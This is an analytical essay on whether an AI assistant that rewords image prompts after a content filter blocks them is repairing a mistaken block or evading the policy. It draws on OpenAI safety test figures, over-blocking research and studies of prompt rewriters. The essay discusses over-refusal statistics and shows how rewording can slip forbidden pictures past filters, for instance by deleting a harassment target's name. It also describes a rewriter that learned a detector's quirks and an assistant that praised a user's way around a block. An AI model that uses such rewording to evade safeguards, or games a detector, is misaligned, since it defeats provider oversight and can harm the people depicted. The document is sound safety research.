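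In 2023, OpenAI cited images with nudity in a medical context as an example of harmful output that broke its content policy. Suppose a nursing instructor asked for an anatomical illustration at that time and a filter blocked it. An assistant might have reworded the prompt in clinical language, reasonably believing that the picture was educational. If the result still showed nudity, the rewrite was evasion, however sensible the request. The same rewrite would be a repair under a policy that allows medical nudity.

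A picture stays in V even if the assistant disagrees with the rule. There may be good reasons to change the rule, and the instructor may have a justified complaint, but rewording the prompt only avoids the rule. Cases are harder when the rule is unclear. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention medical nudity. An assistant with only that document could not tell whether its clinical wording was a repair or an evasion.

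### Harmless pictures with a harmful purpose

Some rules concern what people do with a picture, and a definition based only on what the picture shows gives the wrong answer for these. OpenAI forbids using its services for harassment, and its guidance *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) prohibits users from creating images "as means to" harass or intimidate the person depicted. A cartoon whale breaks no rule about depictions, but it can be part of a bullying campaign if it is sent to a classmate whom other pupils have been mocking for her weight.

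OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users might harass someone in ways that only the recipient would recognize. An output filter would have no reason to block a picture of a whale, for example, even if it was meant to harass someone. Cheng and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they checked pictures for discrimination and breaches of privacy. Some images looked harmless by themselves, so they also gave the prompts to the models judging the images.

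Suppose the user says the whale cartoon is for a classmate, and the assistant mentions her in the image prompt. A filter blocks the prompt. The assistant then deletes the reference to her, and the filter accepts the request for a plain whale. The deletion has removed the prompt's only sign of the forbidden use, so even a monitor that considers intent, like OpenAI's in Images 2.5, has little evidence to use. Yet the change counts as a repair under the definitions above, because the cartoon was never a forbidden depiction and has hardly changed.

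To extend the definitions to this case, let g be the user's purpose, and let V contain pairs of a depiction and a purpose instead of depictions alone. The pair (whale, children's book) is permitted, but (whale, bullying a classmate) is forbidden. Rewording the bullying request does not change g, so the pair remains forbidden and the retry is evasion. For rules that ignore purpose, every pair with the same depiction has the same status, and the simpler definitions still work.

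### Whether evasion requires intent

In the harassment case, the purpose is the user's. A separate question is whether the assistant's rewriting counts as evasion only if the assistant intends to defeat the filter. If so, rewriting by an assistant that is only trying to complete its task is not evasion.

A definition based on outcome fits the purpose of filters, which is to keep certain pictures from appearing. A picture can do the same harm whether the assistant wrote "red liquid" to fool the filter or because the phrase sounded gentler. Similarly, He et al. warn that people who unintentionally produce a copyrighted character by using generic words may still face legal liability.

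Outcomes are also easier to check than intentions. A grader can examine a picture but has to infer an assistant's intentions from its words, which may not reveal why it rewrote the prompt. In the ChatGPT Images 2.0 card, OpenAI says its evaluations have moved from matching content against categories towards assessing the risk of harmful output.

Evidence from text assistants supports this approach, though it concerns the user's intent rather than the assistant's. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, because its training had made it respond to the user's apparent intent.

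Yuan and colleagues proposed training a model on the safety of its answers. Their reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a safe alternative can still score well. In a controlled comparison, the model trained this way gave safer answers than the comparison model when a request could serve good or bad purposes, and about equally safe answers when the request was openly malicious. Although the experiments did not involve retries or image filters, the reward fits the distinction between softening and evasion, since both may please the user but only softening produces something permitted.

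One reason to require intent is that people usually say someone evaded a check when that person meant to get around it. A charge of evasion also implies blame. OpenAI lists "circumventing our safeguards" among forbidden uses and warns that people who do this may lose access, but its policy does not specify whether circumvention has to be deliberate. If unintentional circumvention counts, the user who approved ChatGPT's suggested changes in good faith could face a penalty for wording the assistant chose.

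Intent can also help a provider choose a response. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 card distinguishes visual synonyms, which it treats as a sign that the user wants sexual or suggestive pictures, from innocent prompts that happen to produce them, such as one describing a person enjoying a picnic. OpenAI designed its built-in retry for these accidental cases. A provider may need to respond differently to someone who repeatedly tries to get around the filter, for example by suspending their account.

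Even Yuan and colleagues consider intent. Under the policy they describe, a model should refuse a user who clearly says they want to cause harm, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. This supports considering the user's purpose, as the harassment case requires, but it does not show that evading a filter requires an intent to deceive it.

Defining the label by outcome also makes it depend partly on luck. An assistant might remove a politician's name, expecting the generator to draw a stranger, and the generator might draw the politician anyway. The same prompt could produce a stranger on another run. It would be unfair to call the assistant dishonest only when the politician appears.

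But that objection is about blame, and a provider can judge what a rewrite did separately from whether anyone was at fault. Requiring intent would also misclassify some clear examples. ChatGPT's proposal to "bypass this entirely" sounded as if it intended to evade the filter, but the tulips were permitted, so rewording the prompt without changing them would have been a repair. An assistant that gets a forbidden scene of mutilation accepted by describing it more politely has evaded the filter, even if it was trying to correct a misunderstanding.

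If evasion required intent, an assistant that was sincerely trying to help could never be guilty of it, and one that never considered the policy would be safer from the charge than one that did. Under a definition by outcome, the assistant has to consider whether the original request was permitted before it looks for new words. Believing that the user means well doesn't settle that question unless the rule depends on the user's purpose. The assistant may still get it wrong, because it has to choose the words before it can see the picture.

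## Blocks that are mistakes, and the case for rewording

An assistant that rewords a permitted request after a block, and keeps what it depicts, is not getting around the policy, because the policy never forbade the picture. The strongest argument for rewording builds on this point:

1. Many blocks stop requests that the provider's policy permits.
2. The assistant knows the conversation, so it can often recognise such a block as a mistake.
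3. A new wording gives the user a picture that the policy already allows.
4. Rewording therefore corrects an error and evades nothing.

If the premises are true of a particular request, the conclusion follows, since rewording then corrects a mistake. But the assistant usually has to guess whether they are true, and if it guesses wrong, it can change the request needlessly or evade a correct block.

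### Evidence of over-blocking

Some blocks are obvious mistakes. In the undated forum thread *Why won't ChatGPT draw a stained glass rose?*, a user reports that ChatGPT cited a policy issue when asked to draw one, then said the flag was a mistake. Other participants guessed that OpenAI had put the names of Disney characters, including one called Rose, on a list of blocked words. One participant found this unlikely, and nobody confirmed it.

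In *Worried about being banned*, one user reports that the prompt "cross-stitch giraffe" caused a content violation every time, and another got one for a hand holding an egg. A third says their company had trouble generating a floating cat with OpenAI, but the same prompts caused no violations after it switched to Microsoft's Azure service, so the result apparently depended on whose filter checked the prompt.

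Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected such complaints more systematically in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. In October 2024, these University of Chicago researchers searched seven Reddit forums about six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, for words such as "censor", "ban" and "filter". They found 5,185 posts. After removing the irrelevant ones, they had 1,123 posts with 33,465 comments. They then drew a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments, and at least two researchers coded each item.

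Users of five of the six tools complained that harmless prompts had failed, and users of all six complained that decisions ignored the creative context. A Midjourney user could not make a kitchen scene and blamed the word "cutting" in "cutting board". A Gemini user who asked for a mother and child got a picture only after removing the child from the prompt. One ChatGPT user pointed out that a story set in medieval times will probably contain fighting, as the teacher might also argue.

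These results show that complaints were widespread, but they don't measure how often mistakes happened. The search selected people who were discussing moderation, and one complaint was enough for a tool to count among the five. Some complaints are about text, and users often can't tell a block from a refusal. The discussions also include many cases in which the tools stopped pornography, scams or hate speech, which users of three tools said they appreciated.

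Benchmarks can provide rates of mistaken refusal, but only for the prompts their designers chose. Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on prompts that sound harmful but are not. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused 2.0% on average, while ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 refused 51.7%. DALL·E 3 refused only 18.5% when the researchers called it directly, without ChatGPT. They had kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse, so the rates for ordinary requests are probably much lower. Stable Diffusion refused few of the harmless prompts, but it also responded safely to only 19.5% of the harmful ones.

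More recent tests show large differences between providers. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used neutral descriptions to request 1,831 scenes that tend to evoke stereotypes, three times each. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the requests. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%, including 44.0% of those about race, and it failed all three times to produce a picture of a bartender who had just taken an order. In Google's chat interface, the model answered some such prompts with text instead of a picture, so some of these failures may have been refusals by the model rather than blocks by a filter.

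Newer filters still make such mistakes. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a filter that can stop a picture partway through generation. Its developers adapted it using 200 harmless prompts from Cheng and colleagues' benchmark and tested it on 1,600. It still stopped some harmless prompts that resembled forbidden requests. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) test AI tools for designers of interactive stories, and they also list overzealous safety filters among the limitations they found.

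### OpenAI's tests of the 2025 system

For the launch of 4o image generation in March 2025, OpenAI measured both kinds of error. One score reflects how often the system avoided producing prohibited output, and the other how often it avoided turning down a permitted request. A perfect system would score 1 on both. OpenAI calculated the scores first with only the prompt and output filters, then with the chat model's refusals added.

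| Test prompts | Avoiding unsafe output, filters only | With refusals added | Avoiding over-refusal, filters only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-team data | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red-team data | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human red-team data, adding refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. Both changes were larger for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the category closest to the teacher's battle scene. Unsafe results in that category fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, and over-refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. On the realistic prompts, adding refusals made little difference to either score.

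The difference probably comes from how OpenAI assembled the prompts. The human red-team data came from thousands of conversations in which outside testers looked for weaknesses, sometimes using jailbreaks (tricks for defeating a model's safeguards). Permitted requests in these conversations are often close to what the policy forbids, so a cautious assistant refuses many of them. The realistic prompts reflect the situations OpenAI expected in normal use, where most permitted requests are easier to recognise.

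But the realistic prompts led to more unsafe results than the red-team data, and OpenAI does not explain why. An unsafe rate of about 7% would be surprisingly high for all of ChatGPT's image requests, so the realistic prompts probably concentrate on sensitive subjects. If so, their over-refusal rate of 0.4% with filters alone is not the rate for requests about everyday subjects either.

These tests measured the effect of refusals, not of rewording, and the results apply only to the 2025 system. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its card for Images 2.5 include no comparable over-refusal scores for these later systems. Both cards report tests on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and such tests cannot show whether the filters now block permitted pictures less often.

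### What a mistaken block costs

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang argued for precise limits partly because of what people lose when a model refuses. Jang wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest and easiest, but they force people to justify small everyday benefits, such as a good meme, against hypothetical worst cases. People also tend to overlook the losses from refusals, because nobody sees the pictures and ideas that were never created. OpenAI's staff had repeatedly discovered uses after a launch that they had not imagined, which made them wary of deciding in advance what people should create.

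A refusal can also be insulting. Jang gives the example of the model refusing to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. These refusals implied that the features themselves were offensive.

Repeated blocks can discourage people from trying. One former user of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT wrote on Reddit that warnings "for nothing" had made them afraid to try new ideas, and they eventually stopped using it. Gao said in a University of Chicago news item that the limitations of moderation could lead users to express something other than what they originally intended. An assistant that changes a request needlessly could have the same effect, even though the user gets a picture.

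Jang's reasons support better policies and more accurate filters, but they do not show that an assistant should work around a company's existing filters. Jang was also an OpenAI employee, and the essay defended a product the company had launched that week. Jang did not want fewer restrictions everywhere, and OpenAI chose stronger protections for users under 18.

OpenAI deliberately accepts some mistaken blocks. On close to 4,000 test images, its classifier for uploaded photographs found 97% of the photorealistic children. About one in five of the images it labelled that way did not belong in the category, partly because OpenAI tuned the classifier to be cautious. A mistaken block on a young-looking adult therefore results from a safety margin that OpenAI chose, and an assistant that worked around every such block would remove that margin. This objection to rewording is weak when the request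 is for a picture of a giraffe or a rose, because wrongly allowing one would do no comparable harm.

### Whether the assistant can recognise a mistake

When a filter blocks a request that the assistant considered acceptable, the assistant may have context the filter lacks, such as that a battle scene is for a school book. The assistant hardly needs context to judge a request for a stained glass rose, because no plausible reading of the policy forbids it.

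In less obvious cases, it helps to know what share of blocks are mistakes. This is different from the share of permitted requests that a filter blocks. Let f be the share of requests reaching the filter that are forbidden, r the share of forbidden requests it blocks, and b the share of permitted requests it blocks. The share of blocks that are mistakes is then

(1 − f)b / [(1 − f)b + fr].

Suppose a filter blocks 0.4% of allowed requests, as in OpenAI's realistic test of the filters alone, and 90% of forbidden ones, a figure chosen only for illustration. If one request in a hundred is forbidden, about 31% of blocks are mistakes. If one in a thousand is forbidden, about 82% are, even though the filter is just as accurate. OpenAI's addendum doesn't give the share of real requests that are forbidden, so we can't tell from its scores whether most blocks are mistakes.

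The assistant's own refusals should reduce f by removing many forbidden requests before the filter checks them. The forbidden requests that remain are mostly ones the assistant has misjudged. If the assistant then concludes that the filter must be wrong to block one of them, it is relying on the same misjudgement again.

OpenAI's tests also give some reason to doubt the assistant's judgement. On the human red-team data, adding the assistant's refusals more than doubled the rate of over-refusal, even though the assistant could see the conversation. Despite the assistant and both filters, 2.9% of those tests still ended in unsafe output. So even if such a cautious assistant rarely accepts a forbidden request, its acceptance doesn't guarantee that a request is permitted.

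The assistant may also not know why the filter blocked a request. A Reddit user in Gao and colleagues' sample was making pencil sketches of foxes when a filter withheld one picture out of four, and ChatGPT said it did not know why. Another user thought ChatGPT would invent a reason from the prompt if asked. The assistant may still be able to reword the request correctly, because it can compare the request with the policy without knowing which word caused the block.

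That reply is less convincing when the output filter blocks the picture. A harmless prompt can by chance produce a picture that violates the policy, as one user suggested by comparing the process to a game of random numbers. In that case, the request was allowed, but the filter correctly withheld the picture. If the assistant cannot see the picture, it cannot tell this case from a filter error, and the original wording may not need correcting.

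A user can also mislead the assistant by inventing an innocent purpose over several messages. A filter that checks only the image prompt is less affected by such a story. In *Worried about being banned*, the user who talked with ChatGPT in Japanese reports that it repeatedly described the blocks as probably unintended. When the user got around one block and asked ChatGPT to guess the plan, it guessed the trick correctly and complimented the user on it. An assistant this agreeable may call a block a mistake because the user wants to hear that. Training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Even the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which OpenAI trained to make adversarial requests safe, produced violating images in 6.7% of adversarial attempts before filtering.

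Deception matters less when the policy depends only on what the picture shows. The teacher's drawn battle is permitted whether or not the school book exists, so the assistant does not have to trust the teacher. Hate symbols are harder, because OpenAI allows them in educational or otherwise neutral contexts, and a user can lie about the context. The precise limits that Jang favours often depend on context, which makes the assistant's knowledge of the conversation more useful but also gives dishonest users more reason to mislead the assistant.

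### Whether the user gets the permitted picture

Even if the assistant correctly identifies a block as a mistake, rewording may not get around it. The user who wanted a stained glass rose tried generic descriptions of red flowers and got hibiscus. Some participants got roses by describing the flower or using another name for it, but someone who copied their prompts word for word failed every time. Another participant suspected ChatGPT was putting the word "rose" back when it rewrote the prompts.

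The user who wanted a hand holding an egg had more success with a more detailed description of the same thing. For the cross-stitch giraffe, a participant succeeded by asking for an embroidered design instead. That change could solve the problem for someone who wanted any needlework giraffe, but not for someone planning a cross-stitch pattern.

In Cheng and colleagues' rewriting experiment, image models still refused many harmless prompts after rewording. Google's Imagen 3 refused 50.5% of the rewritten prompts on sexual subjects, down from 68.0% for the originals. Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1 Pro refused 46.0% of those on illegal activities, down from 72.5%. Many of the rewrites also lost part of their original meaning.

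A chat assistant could do better than the rewriter in that experiment, which worked from the prompts alone. The assistant can compare a new version with everything the user has asked for, and the user can reject the result. A missing rose is easy to notice, but a teacher may not notice a missing detail in a crowded battle scene, especially if the assistant removed it without saying so.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

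One participant in the rose thread argued that OpenAI should fix the problem instead of leaving users to work around it. If an assistant quietly rewords a blocked prompt and the second attempt succeeds, the user has a picture and no reason to complain, so the filter's mistake may go unfixed. Developers who use the generator without an assistant would then keep getting errors, as would users whose requests are harder to reword.

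However, a user who learns of a mistaken block may have no effective way to get it corrected. Gao and colleagues also examined the policies of 14 AI tools and found that only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts. Most of these appeals concerned account restrictions, not blocked prompts or pictures. The image tool DreamStudio told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. A user whom OpenAI banned after moderating their DALL·E requests reported waiting five months to recover the account.

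A provider could also find mistaken blocks without waiting for complaints. If it records both the blocked prompt and the reworded one that was accepted, it can compare them to identify words that cause false alarms. Someone would still have to check the requests and pictures against the policy, because a rewording that evades the filter leaves the same kind of record. If the provider relaxed the filter whenever a reworded prompt succeeded, it would also relax it for forbidden requests.

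Gao and colleagues recommend telling users at which stage the system stopped a request and which rule it may have broken. They also suggest that when a filter is likely to be wrong, the system should hide the picture behind a warning or produce a modified version instead of blocking it. They cite earlier research in which people were more satisfied when a language model completed a diverted version of their task than when it refused without explanation. The modification could still be unnecessary, but a provider that builds this option into the filter can record each uncertain case and review it later.

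## Does rewriting make the resulting images safer?

Rewriting a forbidden request makes the result safer only if the new picture complies with the policy. The most useful figures come from OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0. In thinking mode, which tries to turn forbidden requests into permitted ones, the system produced violating images less than a third as often as in its standard (instant) mode. But the filters caught a smaller share of the violating images in thinking mode, so the proportion of pictures that violated the policy and got past every check was nearly the same in both modes.

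### How safe completions work

OpenAI calls the training method behind this rewriting "safe completions". It trains a model to give the most helpful answer that the policy allows, whereas older safety training taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse.

Yuan and colleagues describe the method for text answers. They give a model a request, the relevant policy, and an instruction to consult it, and save the model's reasoning and answer. They then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. Depending on the request, the model learns to answer in full, give only general information, or refuse and suggest something else.

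The model then generates practice answers, and the reward for each is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. For example, a forbidden answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal 0.1 and 1, and a permitted alternative 0.6 and 1. The rewards would be 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model would learn to offer the alternative.

Minor violations receive safety scores between 0 and 1, so multiplying the scores can still favor a borderline answer. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets 0.63, slightly more than the permitted alternative in the example. Training of this kind could therefore remove serious violations but leave some mild ones.

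On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe text answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. These two models differ in many ways, but Yuan and colleagues also found milder failures when they changed only the safety training. The violating pictures from thinking mode may be milder too, which could make them harder for a filter to recognise. OpenAI counted those pictures but didn't grade their severity, so its results can't confirm that they are milder.

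### The test of Images 2.0

OpenAI tested both modes with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI ran the prompts again, for a total of 6,944 attempts. An automated grader decided which images broke the policy, and OpenAI counted how many of those each filter would have caught. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

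| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0% of attempts) | 464 (6.7% of attempts) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2% of violating images) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the output filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed by both, as a share of all attempts | 0.87% | 0.84% |

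The share of attempts that ends in an undetected violation is v(1 − R), where v is the share of attempts that produce a violating image and R is the filters' recall, the share of those images that they catch. In thinking mode, v was about 70% lower, but 1 − R was about three times as high, so the two changes almost cancelled out:

- Instant mode: 22.01% × 3.94% = 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.68% × 12.50% = 0.84%

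If the filters had caught 96.1% of the violating images in thinking mode as well, about 18 would have got through instead of 58.

Neither final rate is very precise. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.3% for instant mode and from about 0.6% to 1.1% for thinking mode, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction. The interval for thinking mode should be wider, because OpenAI used the same prompts more than once. Some prompts also counted more than others, since 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112, and OpenAI does not explain how it distributed the extra runs.

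Even with equal final rates, thinking mode left fewer violations for the filters to stop. Out of every 1,000 attempts, the filters would have caught about 211 violating images in instant mode and 58 in thinking mode. Many people who would have been blocked presumably got a permitted picture instead, although OpenAI did not measure whether those pictures were useful to them.

The rewriting would also matter more if one of the filters were missing. With only the prompt filter, about 50 violating images per 1,000 attempts would have got through in instant mode and 35 in thinking mode. With only the output filter, the numbers would have been 28 and 15. Thinking mode was safer with either filter alone, but not with both together.

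### Why the filters caught a smaller share

OpenAI explains why thinking mode produced fewer violating images but not why the filters caught a smaller share of them. Rewriting may have removed the cases that were easiest to catch. For example, if eight of ten forbidden requests are blunt and two are worded indirectly, a prompt filter that catches only the blunt ones has a recall of 80%. If rewriting turns seven of the blunt requests into permitted pictures and leaves the other three requests unchanged, the filter catches one of those three. Its recall falls to 33%, although no request has become harder to detect.

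Another possibility is that the thinking model reworded some blunt, forbidden requests in neutral language without changing the picture enough to make it permitted. A filter that would have blocked the original might then accept the new version. This would have the same effect as evasion, even though no filter had blocked anything yet.

The published counts allow a closer look, because they show how far the two filters overlapped. Here are the results for every 1,000 attempts:

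| | Instant mode | Thinking mode | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating images both filters would catch | 150.7 | 24.9 | 83% |
| Only the prompt filter would catch | 19.3 | 7.1 | 63% |
| Only the output filter would catch | 41.5 | 26.5 | 36% |
| Neither would catch | 8.7 | 8.4 | 4% |

The reduction was largest for violations that both filters could detect and almost zero for those that neither could. We would expect this if rewriting removed the easy cases. A model that recognises forbidden requests probably recognises many of the same ones that the filters do, especially if the company trained all of them on similar policies.

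Cleaner wording alone cannot explain the results. It would have left the number of violating images unchanged and increased the number that the prompt filter missed, but both numbers fell. The output filter's recall also fell by about ten percentage points. If that filter checks only the finished image, neutral wording would not affect it, so the violations in the remaining images were probably less obvious.

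Despite the overall improvement, some rewrites may have cleaned up the wording without making the image safer. Among violating images that the output filter caught, the prompt filter also flagged the prompts for 78% in instant mode but only 48% in thinking mode. Among those that the output filter missed, the share fell from 69% to 46%. So the text gave the prompt filter less to detect in thinking mode, even when the output filter gave the same verdict on the images. The thinking model may have cleaned up the wording, or it may have softened the blunt requests, so that the remaining violating images came from requests that were indirect from the start.

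To separate these explanations, we would need to know which text the prompt filter checked. OpenAI does not say whether it was the user's original words, the rewritten prompt or both. If the filter checked only the original words, rewriting could not have changed what it flagged, because both modes started with the same prompts. The drop in recall would then have to come from a change in which requests led to violations. If it checked the rewritten prompt, both explanations remain possible.

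The modes also differ in more than rewriting. Thinking mode can search the web and generate several images from one prompt, which could change how often it produces a forbidden picture and how obvious the violation is. A better experiment would keep the generator fixed, run the same filter on each prompt before and after rewriting, and grade the pictures from both versions. Publishing the results for each prompt would show whether rewriting had made that request permissible or only harder to detect.

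Even that experiment would not show what happens after a block, because the thinking model in OpenAI's test rewrote prompts before any filter had blocked them. An assistant whose prompt has just been rejected may change the words mainly to get the prompt accepted. But filters tend to block the more obvious requests, which may be the easiest to soften. The violation rate after a block could therefore be higher or lower than 6.7%.

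### Images 2.5

OpenAI's September 2026 tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 compared two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. The tests again used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, but OpenAI reported only the final outcomes. The table gives the results for all prompts and for two very different categories.

| Prompts | Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
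| All | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Political | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Political | Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |

Sunburst showed few violating pictures for either sexual or political prompts, but for different reasons. The filters blocked nearly nine in ten attempts with sexual prompts, while about nine in ten attempts with political prompts ended in a safe picture without a block. Political requests may be easier to turn into something permitted, or the political prompts may have been less likely to produce violations in the first place. OpenAI does not report how many prompts the system rewrote, so it is unclear how many of the safe pictures resulted from rewriting.

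The improvements in the last column are uncertain. The overall rate was 1.64% for Images 2.0, 1.41% for Flare and 1.09% for Sunburst, which is a third lower than for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that no difference in the share of violating pictures shown was statistically significant, either overall or in any category. In the sexual category, for example, the percentages fit a sample of 193 prompts, in which Sunburst would have shown one violating picture and Images 2.0 four.

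OpenAI says the new models' minor regressions were not statistically significant either. For requests about wrongdoing, for example, Sunburst showed violating pictures in 2.86% of cases, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. Sunburst's overall increase in safe pictures and decrease in blocks were statistically significant, but OpenAI did not adjust for the many comparisons it made.

The September figures aren't directly comparable with April's. Images 2.0 let through 1.64% in the September test but 0.87% or 0.84% in April, depending on the mode. Since the same product scored so differently, any difference between Sunburst's 1.09% and the April results would mostly reflect changes in how OpenAI ran the tests. OpenAI also doesn't report recall separately for the two filters in September, so the newer results cannot show whether rewriting still leaves violations that are harder to catch.

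### Milder words and safer pictures

In 2023, ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3 to remove the names of public figures. To test the safeguards, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts requesting public figures, then used a face detector, GPT-4's image recognition and human reviewers to find them in the resulting images. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from an early version of DALL·E 3 and in none from the launch version.

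Like the 0.7% rate on prompts from the early trial, this result reflects all the launch safeguards together. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that changed only the rewriting. Users in the trial asked for public figures less explicitly than GPT-4 did, which may be why a few still got through. The early model could produce an image of a public figure from a phrase as vague as "a famous pop-star", which contains no name for a rewriter to remove.

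*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) reports that DALL·E 3's rewriting lowered a text toxicity score by a median of about 84% in prompts that the system accepted. A lower score does not show that the image is safer, because the score measures only the words, and the generator can draw the same thing from milder ones.

How dangerous a text is also depends on the generator that receives it, so a score based on the text alone can't predict the result for every generator. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave the same unsafe prompts to seven image models with their external safeguards turned off, and generated ten images per prompt with each model. On one set of long, descriptive prompts, an automated classifier judged 20% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo unsafe, compared with 61% of those from Janus Pro.

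Some images counted as safe only because the generator had failed. Leng and colleagues examined 50 prompts with complicated wording and found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images, such as garbled text or meaningless patches, in 80.0% of attempts. When they replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, the rate was still 75.5%. The classifier passed nearly all the damaged images that came from unsafe prompts. A rewriter could therefore appear to improve safety by producing prompts that a weak generator can't handle, and the same prompts might produce forbidden images with a better generator.

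A simple inequality shows what a rewrite has to do. Let u(x) be the probability that prompt x produces a violating image, and u(x′) the probability after rewriting. Let D be the total variation distance between the pictures that the two prompts produce, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of pictures. Then

u(x′) ≥ u(x) − D.

This follows directly, because the violating images are one such set. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) prove a more general version in *SPOT*, for any safety score between 0 and 1. Reducing the share of violating images a prompt produces from 60% to 10%, for example, requires a D of at least 0.5. A rewrite that changes the words but leaves the range of pictures the same has D = 0 and cannot make the result safer. A large D does not guarantee a safer result, because the rewrite can replace one forbidden picture with another.

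### Looking at the picture before rewording

A rewriter can avoid some of these problems if it is also given the generated picture. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, the generator first draws the user's original prompt. The rewriter, a model that can process both text and images, then compares the picture with the prompt and either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt for the generator to try, up to three times. Training rewarded the rewriter for safer pictures and for pictures that matched the original request, with a bonus for keeping a picture when further changes would bring little improvement.

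Its developers tested it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image model, on 50 prompts in each of six categories, including violence and self-harm. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. They compared the results with those of POSI, an earlier rewriter that uses only the text.

| | Flagged by the main detectors | Flagged by a different classifier |
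|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% | 25% |
| Text-only rewriting (POSI) | 24% | 13% |
| After one chance to revise with the picture | 18% | 14% |
| After up to three chances | 13% | 11% |

Text-only rewriting halved the share of flagged pictures, so a rewriter can make results safer without seeing them. A rewriter that looked at the pictures reduced the share further, but much of the extra reduction disappeared when the developers used a different classifier. One of the main detectors had also supplied the safety reward during training, and the rewriter had probably learned some of its quirks. So even feedback from pictures can teach a model to pass a detector instead of making the picture safer.

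Extra revisions also made the pictures match the users' original prompts less closely, with the matching score falling from 0.233 after one chance to revise to 0.212 after three. Many of the rewriter's changes may have been unnecessary. About half the original pictures passed the main detectors, but the rewriter kept only 7.9% of the pictures at the first opportunity. A larger version kept 36.8%, and its pictures matched the prompts better, with a similar safety result.

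Lee and colleagues compared the same two rewriters using Stable Diffusion 1.5. On a set of unsafe prompts, detectors flagged 15% of the pictures after text-only rewriting and 8% after rewriting with pictures. But both also altered harmless requests. On ordinary image captions, the score for how well pictures matched the text fell from 33.4 without rewriting to 28.5 with text-only rewriting and 30.1 with rewriting with pictures.

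The SPOT method leaves a prompt alone if it already seems safe enough. Otherwise, a language model looks for the closest safer wording, and another model checks the resulting picture. SPOT reduced the share of images flagged to 6% and kept the score for harmless captions at 33.4. If every attempt fails the picture check, SPOT still returns the last image, so a company using it would need an output filter that could withhold the picture.

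DALL·E 3's retry for accidentally suggestive results also began after an image had been generated. OpenAI reported that innocent-sounding prompts likely to produce such results did so 0.7% of the time at launch, but it did not publish the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

An assistant that reacts to a prompt filter has no picture to check. If it changes "blood" to "red liquid" and the filter accepts the prompt, that acceptance doesn't show whether the scene contains less blood. The picture-based rewriter would check the next image and could reject it if the blood was still there.

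The two kinds of feedback also reward different changes. Rewarding a rewriter for safe pictures encourages it to change the forbidden part of the scene. If an assistant instead treats acceptance by the prompt filter as success, it can succeed by changing only the wording, and then only the output filter can block the picture.

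## How repeated attempts change what a filter lets through

The argument for calling repeated rewording evasion is that it gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a filter correctly blocks a request for a photorealistic close-up of mutilated soldiers, and the assistant rewords the prompt until the filter accepts it. Some of the new versions may still describe the forbidden picture. If the filter wrongly accepts one of them and no later check catches the picture, the user receives it.

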